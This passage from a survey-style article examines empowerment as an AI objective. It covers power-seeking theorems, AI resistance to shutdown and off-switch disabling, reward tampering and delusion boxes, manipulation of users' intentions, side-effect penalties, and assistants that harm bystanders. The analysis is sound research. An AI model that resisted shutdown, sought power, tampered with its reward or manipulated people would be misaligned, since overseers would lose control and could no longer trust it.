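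The three quantities also have to be combined. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a computer-controlled companion acted on a weighted sum of such terms. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion first saved itself, though the player took minor damage as a result, and then rescued the player. Asimov's strict ranking would have forbidden this, but the player may well have been better off with a living companion. Some small gain in human empowerment is also nearly always available, so a robot following a strict ranking would almost never act on the other two terms.

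Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because it would then keep itself in working order so that it could help people. They have not tested this, and consider the method best suited to short-term interactions. The companion in the dungeon game looked two steps ahead. Addiction can develop over months, so the short horizon is a serious limitation for preventing it.

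### Serving values without knowing them

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI alignment, makes a much broader claim. He argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and only needs to empower people. His argument, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), has three premises:

1. Long-term plans for nearly all goals converge on gaining power and options.
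2. An approximate drive towards empowerment is useful for building AGI.
3. AGI will learn models of itself and of other agents.

He concludes that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one would differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise. Both would predict possible futures, find an agent in each and estimate that agent's empowerment. The selfish AGI would look for itself, and the altruistic one for the people it serves.

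Cannell gives a formal version of the claim about convergence. Let $V(w_t)$ be how much a person values the world at time $t$, $P(w_t)$ their power in it, and $f$ a procedure that finds the best plan. Then, for a wide class of values,

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the person cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and the best plan for gaining power approaches the best plan for getting what they want.

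*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that gives this view some mathematical support. If one action leads to a set of futures, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first plus others, then the second action is more likely to be optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose a left-hand path leads to one place, a right-hand path leads to a choice of three others, and each place is equally likely to be the person's favourite. The right-hand path is then best three times out of four. A helper that can keep only one path open should keep that one, but one time in four it will have closed off the place the person wanted to go.

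The premise about an empowerment drive has weaker support. Cannell lists many agents that behave sensibly when driven by empowerment or something like it, but grants that their worlds are simple and that the agents often know in advance how those worlds work. Today's most capable AI systems are language models, which developers train to predict text and then to complete tasks and satisfy users. An empowerment drive may still be useful, but these models have no explicit estimate of their own empowerment, so developers cannot make them altruistic by replacing it with an estimate of someone else's.

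The premise about modelling other agents is the easiest to accept, though an AI can model a person well without caring about them. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks what training would make it care. A person who finds someone else's helplessness unpleasant can remove the feeling by helping, but also by not thinking about the other person or by deciding that the other person does not count. An AI that learned either of the last two habits would have wireheaded on its concern for people. Cannell replies that empowerment would be the AI's core utility function, not a concept it happened to learn. He agrees that pointing this function at the right thing in the AI's world model is a fundamental problem, but says that builders of a selfish AGI would face it too.

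Even with a perfect pointer, maximum empowerment might not be good for people. Another commenter imagines a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions would have enormous effects, so the channel capacity would be very high, but the person could not use those effects to get anything they wanted. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, instead counts the goals a person could reliably attain.

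Byrnes's main objection is that an AI that maximised his empowerment would have no particular reason to preserve his values. He compares two plans. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to him on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing him to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday he gathers more resources himself. Both leave him more powerful, and he cannot see how the formula would favour the first. He credits a related point to Charlie Steiner. One comment in the discussion compares changing values to water running downhill to the ocean, where it carries no trace of which river it came from. If nearly every goal leads people to pursue power, then their pursuit of power is almost no evidence of which goal they began with.

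Cannell answers that brainwashing would be inefficient, because an AI more capable than any human could produce wealth for Byrnes faster than a brainwashed Byrnes could. The AI would also have to preserve his identity, because empowerment has to belong to the same agent over time.

The answer about efficiency covers earning wealth but not giving it away. Suppose the AI hands two people 100 units of wealth each, and one of them gives 10 units a year to strangers. After five years, she has 50 units and the other still has 100. However productive the AI is, it could keep her more powerful by making her less generous. The requirement to preserve her identity would help only if her generosity counted as part of that identity. To decide whether it does, the AI's designers would need the kind of detailed account of human values that Cannell hopes to do without.

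He concedes that pure empowerment might strip away some human values, though he thinks not most of them. He suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, and he expects short-term wants to be much easier to model. Byrnes replies that the values most at odds with empowerment are the ones that determine what the future will contain.

### Giving a leader more choice

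Cannell cites the experiments of Franzmeyer and colleagues as an early test of the idea. They trained helpers to increase the choice of another agent, the leader, without telling the helpers what the leader wanted. Their simplest measure counts the states the leader could be in after $n$ steps. A second measure, entropic choice, also takes account of how likely each state is:

$$EC^n = H\big(S_{t+n} \mid A^{\text{helper}}, \pi_L, s_t\big).$$

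Here $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy and $s_t$ is the current state. The formula includes the helper's actions $A^{\text{helper}}$ because the state includes the helper's position, and the helper could otherwise raise its score by moving at random. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the result, calculated from the leader's own behaviour. Unlike empowerment, entropic choice does not subtract noise.

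In one grid world, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In another, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead-end passage, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader to get the apple and then trained the helper, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps.

Helpers with a long horizon that gave enough weight to the future opened the door and kept clear of the passage. Helpers with a short horizon did neither, and those that also gave a lot of weight to the future stood in the mouth of the passage and shut the leader out. A leader in a narrow passage can reach few cells in the next step or two, so the helper kept its score up by keeping the leader out of the passage, and so away from the apple. With a horizon of 12 steps, which is effectively unlimited in a world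 this small, the passage no longer appeared to restrict where the leader could go.

A longer horizon does not always help. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, at every horizon from 1 to 12. It opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so a horizon of 2 was the only setting that worked in both worlds. They suspect that the quantity this method calculates in practice also includes the helper's own empowerment.

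For larger worlds, they used a measure that takes less computation, called immediate choice, which is the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game where two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the leader averaged 55% of the maximum immediate choice and received 94% of the maximum reward with a cooperative partner, compared with 19% and 4% with a random one. A helper trained only on the leader's immediate choice was about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward.

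In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers had been trained to maximise its choice rather than its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the reward changed mainly when the leader was caught, whereas the measure of choice gave the helpers feedback at every step. In a test without movement, a helper divided three kinds of resources between two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, 8% when it knew their rewards and 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice.

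These results show that more choice often goes with more reward in small games. But immediate choice would be a poor guide to human welfare, because it is highest when the leader is completely undecided, so a helper could raise it by confusing the leader. In these experiments, the leaders' policies were fixed while the main helpers trained, so the helpers could change the leaders' circumstances but not how the leaders made decisions.

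### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

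The method starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely the rest is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability for the next $i$ tokens, and $\eta$ is a threshold in bits. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The joint probability is 0.91 for the first three and 0.46 for all four. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

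Entropy is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later program cannot exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is easy to predict, the programmer therefore loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. The reverse does not hold, since a variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The measure also depends on what programmers usually write, not on everything they could write.

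Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. The table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants they tried.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
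| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of one to about two percentage points, so the gap for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer could be chance. The other gaps are larger. The comparison does not include a simulated programmer working alone, so it does not show how much any assistant helped.

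A double-blind study also compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each of the 18 participants used each assistant for 15 minutes, and 78% said they would rather use Empower. Empower made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also scored higher on relevance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

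For this study, Ellis and colleagues raised the threshold to 4 bits because people in a pilot had preferred it. At this setting, the assistant can write continuations with a probability as low as about 6%, so it can continue past three points where two alternatives are equally likely. Some of the measured uncertainty is artificial, because the model used to estimate predictability was not given the task. Still, the setting people preferred left more of the decisions to the assistant than the one used in the simulations.

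The study is a weak test of whether empowerment prevents manipulation. Empower learns from finished programs and gets no reward when a user accepts a suggestion or seems pleased, so its training gives it no incentive to flatter or mislead anyone. That protection comes from the lack of user feedback in training. A more direct test would train an assistant on users' approval and add an empowerment term.

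### Manipulated intentions and addiction

Many researchers define a safe AI as one that does what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) object in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI can also change what people intend, and that making people simpler and more predictable may be easier than solving their problems. Even a truthful AI with no desire for power could manipulate people in these ways.

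Proponents of this view argue that people might not notice losing influence. Psychologists distinguish the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, from actually causing an event. The brain seems to produce this feeling partly by comparing what it expected with what happened, and experimenters have induced it falsely by showing people cues too brief to notice consciously. People also tend to experience a thought as their own regardless of what led to it. A person's real influence could therefore shrink while their sense of control stayed the same, and asking them whether they felt in control would not reveal the loss.

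Their remedy is to score agency separately from what people ask for. If $f(g_i)$ is the value of a goal $g_i$ to a person's long-term well-being, allowing for their ability to achieve it, then the agency score after an action $a$ is

$$K'(a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1}),$$

where $U_i$ is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ if it has lost value. The AI maximises this score plus its estimate of how well the action serves the person's intentions. The factor is there to stop a large gain in one goal from making up for the loss of another.

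Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 9 and lower the other to 2. A plain sum rises from 10 to 11, which favors the action. Multiplying the lowered goal's value by a penalty factor of 0.2 gives $9 + 0.4 = 9.4$, which counts against it. But if the action raises one goal to 11 and destroys the other, the score is $11 + 0 = 11$ whatever the penalty factor, because the factor multiplies zero. As written, the formula fails to penalize the destruction of a goal, the case it was meant for. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would fix this. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the score would be $11 - 5 = 6$.

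This measure also differs from empowerment more than it seems to, because it requires the AI to identify which goals are good for people, whereas empowerment, as a channel capacity, does not depend on goals. Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI could start by checking its actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would bring back the reliance on language that Salge and Polani wanted to avoid.

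In the first simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a person chooses at random among four actions that give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 on average. An AI that learns by watching should favor none of them. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it ranked the actions first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. Its recommendations would therefore be uneven even though the person had no preference. But the recommendations did not affect the person, who therefore lost no agency. Mitelut and colleagues also report that when an AI can affect people's values, it can change their goals drastically even if its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. How far this applies outside a simulation depends on how recommendations change people's values, which the researchers have not measured.

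The preprint says that agency "needs to be separated explicitly" from other objectives. The abstract of *Position* (2024), the version they published at a machine learning conference, says only that it may need to be.

A more sweeping proposal would have a superintelligent AI maximise the agency of every intelligent being, including animals. The AI would help each being do whatever it wanted within its own domain, which would end where another's began. If one person wanted to build a house on a field and another wanted to keep the field, the AI would help them negotiate without manipulating either. The proposal treats addiction as lost agency. The AI would keep people free from addictive stimuli and could intervene if it judged that somebody had lost their agency to an addiction.

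The standard formula would not support that judgment in most cases. A person addicted to gambling can physically walk past the casino, so the formula counts walking past as an option. Over a long horizon, the person's empowerment would fall as their money ran out, but the formula would not measure their loss of self-control. Cannell describes a similar problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation counts that wealth as already within your reach. He suggests counting only what an agent could realistically do. For addiction, that would mean deciding which actions are beyond a person's willpower, and under this proposal the AI would make that decision, even if it contradicted what the person says they want.

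## The view that rewarding influence creates a worse danger

Critics of the empowerment term object that it gives an AI a reason to seek influence, which is what would make a badly designed AI dangerous. A wireheaded machine that has gone passive only fails to do its job. If Lenat found Eurisko in its "dead" mode in the morning, he could still change its rules. An AI that values its own influence has a reason to prevent such changes if they involve turning it off, because a machine that is off can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

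With the empowerment term, an agent loses more if someone shuts it down. In the earlier example where wireheading gives a reward of 10 per step, the weight on empowerment has to exceed 3.13 per bit to deter it. At that weight, each step of honest work is worth about 10 to the agent, 0.6 from the task and 9.4 from its 3 bits of influence. An honest agent without the term would lose only 0.6 per step from shutdown, so the term makes the loss about 17 times as large.

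The formula also counts other people's independent choices as noise. Suppose the lamp switch misfired 10% of the time because a person sometimes reversed the AI's choice. The AI could recover the lost 0.47 bits by locking the person out. A person who carried out the AI's instructions would add to its empowerment, much as an extra arm would.

Wireheading is the lesser harm only if the wireheaded machine is passive. An agent that has seized its reward signal and plans far ahead would also lose a reward of 10 per step if someone shut it down, so it has as much reason to resist as the honest agent with the empowerment term. The critics' comparison works best for systems like Eurisko, which stop doing anything.

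### Why most reward functions favour staying on

The main mathematical support for the critics is the theorem that Franzmeyer and colleagues cited in favour of keeping a person's options open. It concerns agents with no empowerment term. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. They describe each policy $\pi$ by how often it visits each state, counting later visits for less:

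$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy. Each action leaves the agent with a set of lists of visits to choose from. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list in the second set into a list in the first.

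The proof pairs each reward function that makes the action with fewer options better with one that makes the action with more options better. Swapping the rewards of paired states turns the first function into the second, because the action with more options then leads to a copy of everything that made the other action attractive. "Most" reward functions therefore favour keeping options open in the sense that, among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states, at least as many favour the action with more options as the action with fewer.

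The shutdown result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where they end up matter. An agent that has shut down stays in a single state, whereas a running agent can usually settle in many others. Suppose an agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, in which the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

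The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and irregular noise can break the symmetry the theorem requires. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the result to many agents that do not act optimally, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. The idea that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture in the original paper.

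An empowerment term would strengthen the preference for staying on. Suppose an agent can stay on or shut down, and each option has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Without the term, shutting down is better half the time. If staying on also provides 3 bits of empowerment at a weight of 0.2 per bit, shutting down is better only when its reward is more than 0.6 higher, which happens 8% of the time.

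### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. To support fears of an existential catastrophe, the theorems would have to show that many kinds of AI would pursue power so strongly that they permanently disempowered humanity. Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker tendency. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI might likewise value its options without being willing to do whatever it takes to keep them. Thorstad also cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

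Counting reward functions also leaves out how people choose them. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts make a harmful one best, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need a separate argument for this claim.

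In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI might, for example, count sheep. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the AI's other options, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. One response is that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much alike and treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. The other response is that the agent really would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make the agent harmless.

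These objections are weaker against an AI with an empowerment term. Its designers made it value influence on purpose, so nobody has to count hypothetical reward functions to show that it does. It might well enter Dreamland, because being able to reach any of 1,000 states in one step is worth about 10 bits of empowerment. But an agent that retreats into a private world where its actions affect nobody else has a problem much like wireheading.

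Thorstad's point about degree still applies. The case that an empowerment term encourages resistance to shutdown is stronger than the case that it encourages a takeover, because empowerment grows only logarithmically with the number of outcomes an agent controls. Doubling that number adds one bit, and a robot with five actions gains nothing from controlling more of the world once it reaches its limit of 2.32 bits per step. The limit is much higher for a system that produces text. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a 1,000-token message can carry about 16,600 bits.

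### Power as a goal in itself

The power-seeking in the theorem is instrumental, meaning that the agent seeks power because it helps to earn reward. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argue that power-seeking can also be intrinsic. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by how likely it is, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids the exhaustive planning by learning to predict its own behaviour from a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$. Hayashi and Takahashi give it the rule

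$$\arg\max_a \left\{ Q(h,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)} \right\},$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ is a weight. The average of the logarithm under $\pi^*$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$. It measures how far the mixture is from the optimal policy and is zero when they match.

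The link to empowerment comes from a common way of estimating it. A model looks at an outcome and tries to work out which actions the agent took. The better the model does, the closer the estimate comes to the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the model's guesses with $\zeta$ and the correct probabilities with $\pi^*$, so that over $k$ steps

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i),$$

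averaged over possible histories. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that a universal AI maximises empowerment, and that it may therefore seek power even when it has no immediate reward to gain. They warn that this could apply even to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity.

The equation supports the weaker conclusion that bringing $\zeta$ closer to $\pi^*$ makes the estimate of the agent's influence more accurate, but does not increase the influence itself. In the locked cell, the two policies could match perfectly and variational empowerment would reach its maximum, which is zero. Once they match, the extra term is also zero for every action the optimal policy might take, and the agent behaves like AIXI, which maximises reward. The original Self-AIXI has $\lambda = 0$, so its rule does not include the term. Hayashi and Takahashi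 present no experiments.

An agent with a mixed objective does not have to derive the value of influence from its other goals, because its designers have made influence a goal in itself. This removes a possible safeguard, which is to limit an agent's interest in power by giving it a small task. Suppose a robot's only task is to deliver one parcel. Once the parcel has arrived, a pure reward-maximiser gains nothing more from staying on. A robot with an empowerment term still gains from every further step in which it has influence.

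### Penalising influence instead

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggest the opposite, subtracting empowerment from the reward to prevent side effects, the damage an agent does to things its reward function doesn't cover. The penalty would discourage the agent from getting into positions where it could easily cause such damage, even if those positions were convenient for its task. In principle, it could also discourage an agent from gathering power to use later.

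A penalty on empowerment would make some kinds of wireheading more attractive. In the grid example, tampering in the locked cell yields 0.4 more reward than honest work, but the agent loses 2.32 bits of empowerment. With a penalty of $\beta$ per bit, the advantage of tampering grows to $0.4 + 2.32\beta$. The penalty would also hinder useful work, which often requires large effects on some part of the world. Designers could exempt the parts that matter for the task, but they would have to specify those parts. Bits are also a poor measure of the size of an effect, since a switch that controls a city's electricity can count as only one bit.

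Amodei and colleagues recognise that the penalty has problems and call for variants that capture influence more precisely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) mentions penalising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible damage but encourage interference, meaning that the agent stops changes that would otherwise have happened. Penalising only reductions in empowerment would miss some damage. For example, an agent that destroyed one object and gained control of another could end up with the same number of bits of empowerment.

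### Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in an agent's abilities in either direction. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, and it calculates how well it could do on each of them. The agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

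$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the main task, $Q_i$ is the most reward the agent can expect from extra goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 7 and 5 causes a total change of 4, which is 40% of their original total of 10. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty is about 0.27.

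The penalty is deliberately the same for the rise from 4 to 7 as for a fall from 4 to 1. An agent might expect people to shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding from them would then leave it able to achieve more than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, or block a pallet on its way to a person. They generated the extra reward functions at random, so the functions carried no information about which side effects mattered. The table shows Turner's reported results for different versions of the method and for an agent with no penalty.

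| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Comparison with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

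The version without look-ahead failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as it was in the experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it one step later is worth 249, a difference of only 1. The full method compared disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown, so the difference was much larger.

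In the thesis, Turner reports that the method also scaled to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of patterns that evolve on a grid, without making agents worse at their tasks. Turner does not claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values $Q_i$ with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

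These studies do not test wireheading, and the original formula would be a weak defence against it. An agent that shut itself in the locked cell to tamper with its reward would lose most of its abilities, and the method would penalise it for that, but only once. After the agent is in the cell, all its actions have the same effect as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero. Even if the agent could no longer achieve any of its extra goals, it would receive a single penalty of 0.67 and gain 0.4 more than honest work at every step, so the extra reward would exceed the penalty after two steps. An empowerment term would penalise the agent at every step it spent in the cell.

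### Helping one person at another's expense

Rewarding an AI for increasing people's influence instead of its own can also do harm when several people are involved. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, an earlier version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, moved around the same grid. Each person earned a reward by reaching a goal, in some grids after collecting a key. Both could occupy the goal square at once, so neither had to lose for the other to win. The assistant did not know their goals and maximised one of four measures of the user's influence or choice, including an approximation of empowerment that assumed the user moved at random.

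In all four example grids, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence with every measure, although nothing in its objective referred to the bystander. In one grid, the user started trapped behind boxes. The assistant pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, blocking the bystander, although moving out of the way would have helped the user just as much. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often during training.

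Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and the goal to make 110 versions of the hallway grid. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. The result therefore did not depend on whether the two people had the same goal or competing ones. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version, so the test doesn't measure how common the problem would be elsewhere. The researchers designed the grid by hand and note that the effect requires a bottleneck.

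They also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had caused harm, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, but the user's fell. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the assistant is supposed to serve its user or everyone present. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take.

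### Would leaving the term out be safer?

Defenders of an empowerment term reply that capable agents will seek power anyway. Cannell's argument that long-term plans converge on power leads to this conclusion, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues gives it some support. But defenders who rely on the theorem cannot also use Thorstad's objections to dismiss the critics. If the theorem doesn't apply well to real systems, an AI without the term may have little incentive to seek power. Even if the theorem does apply well, the term strengthens that incentive and keeps it in place after the task is finished.

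A better reply is that a term for human influence makes the AI try to increase the human's power instead of its own. If the person controls the lamp and the AI sometimes reverses their choice, the AI's interference is now the noise that reduces the person's influence, so the AI has a reason to stop. Turner and colleagues cite research on games in which agents that minimised a player's empowerment acted as adversaries, while agents that maximised human empowerment were helpful.

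The designers still have to decide how to combine different people's influence. Suppose an action raises one person's empowerment from 2 bits to 5 and lowers another's from 3 to 1. The sum rises from 5 to 6, so an AI that maximises the sum would take the action, even though the lowest individual level falls from 2 bits to 1. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to people with little power, which reduces the value it assigns to such trades.

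Even a fair measure of human influence could give an AI a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose its help gives a person 3 bits of empowerment, and having a working off-switch gives them 1 more. If the AI disables the switch, the person loses 1 bit for certain. If it leaves the switch alone and the person uses it, they lose the 3 bits that came from its help. An AI that maximised the person's expected empowerment would therefore disable the switch if it thought there was more than a one in three chance that the person would use it.

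## The view that the utility function should be repaired instead

An empowerment term leaves the original reward in place and is meant to outweigh it. Other researchers would rather repair the reward. In their view, agents wirehead because designers define success by what the agent observes, so an agent that controls its observations can succeed without doing anything else. If designers instead defined success by the state of the world, the agent would gain nothing by falsifying its observations.

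In the earlier example, tampering yields a reward of 10 per step, and only a heavy weight on empowerment deters it. If the agent instead values the finished work itself, tampering that leaves the work undone is worth 0, whether the signal reads 10 or $10^{16}$. No empowerment term is then needed to deter it.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward-maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

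### Four agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau make the basic argument for this diagnosis. They divide the agent's surroundings into the delusion box and an inner environment, which represents the real world. Each action consists of something the agent does in the inner environment and a program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the program passes observations through unchanged, and the agent has to discover from experience that the box exists.

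They then compare four idealised agents, which plan as well as AIXI and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, which count once | Produces those observations |
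| Prediction-seeking | Each observation it predicts correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

The reward-seeking agent has to weigh the box against the chance that there is no box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box and $r$ its average reward if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, because the box yields a reward of 1 if it exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. The agent therefore starts to use the box, at the latest, when

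$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.71. Designers could raise it to about 0.95 by giving the agent a reward of 0.95 for honest work, but it stays below 1 as long as the reward for honest work is less than the maximum. Enough evidence that the box exists will therefore always raise the agent's confidence above the threshold.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so it prefers the quickest route to observations that satisfy the goal. If honest work would take ten steps and faking the result takes three, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a sequence it has written itself without the errors it makes in predicting a complicated world.

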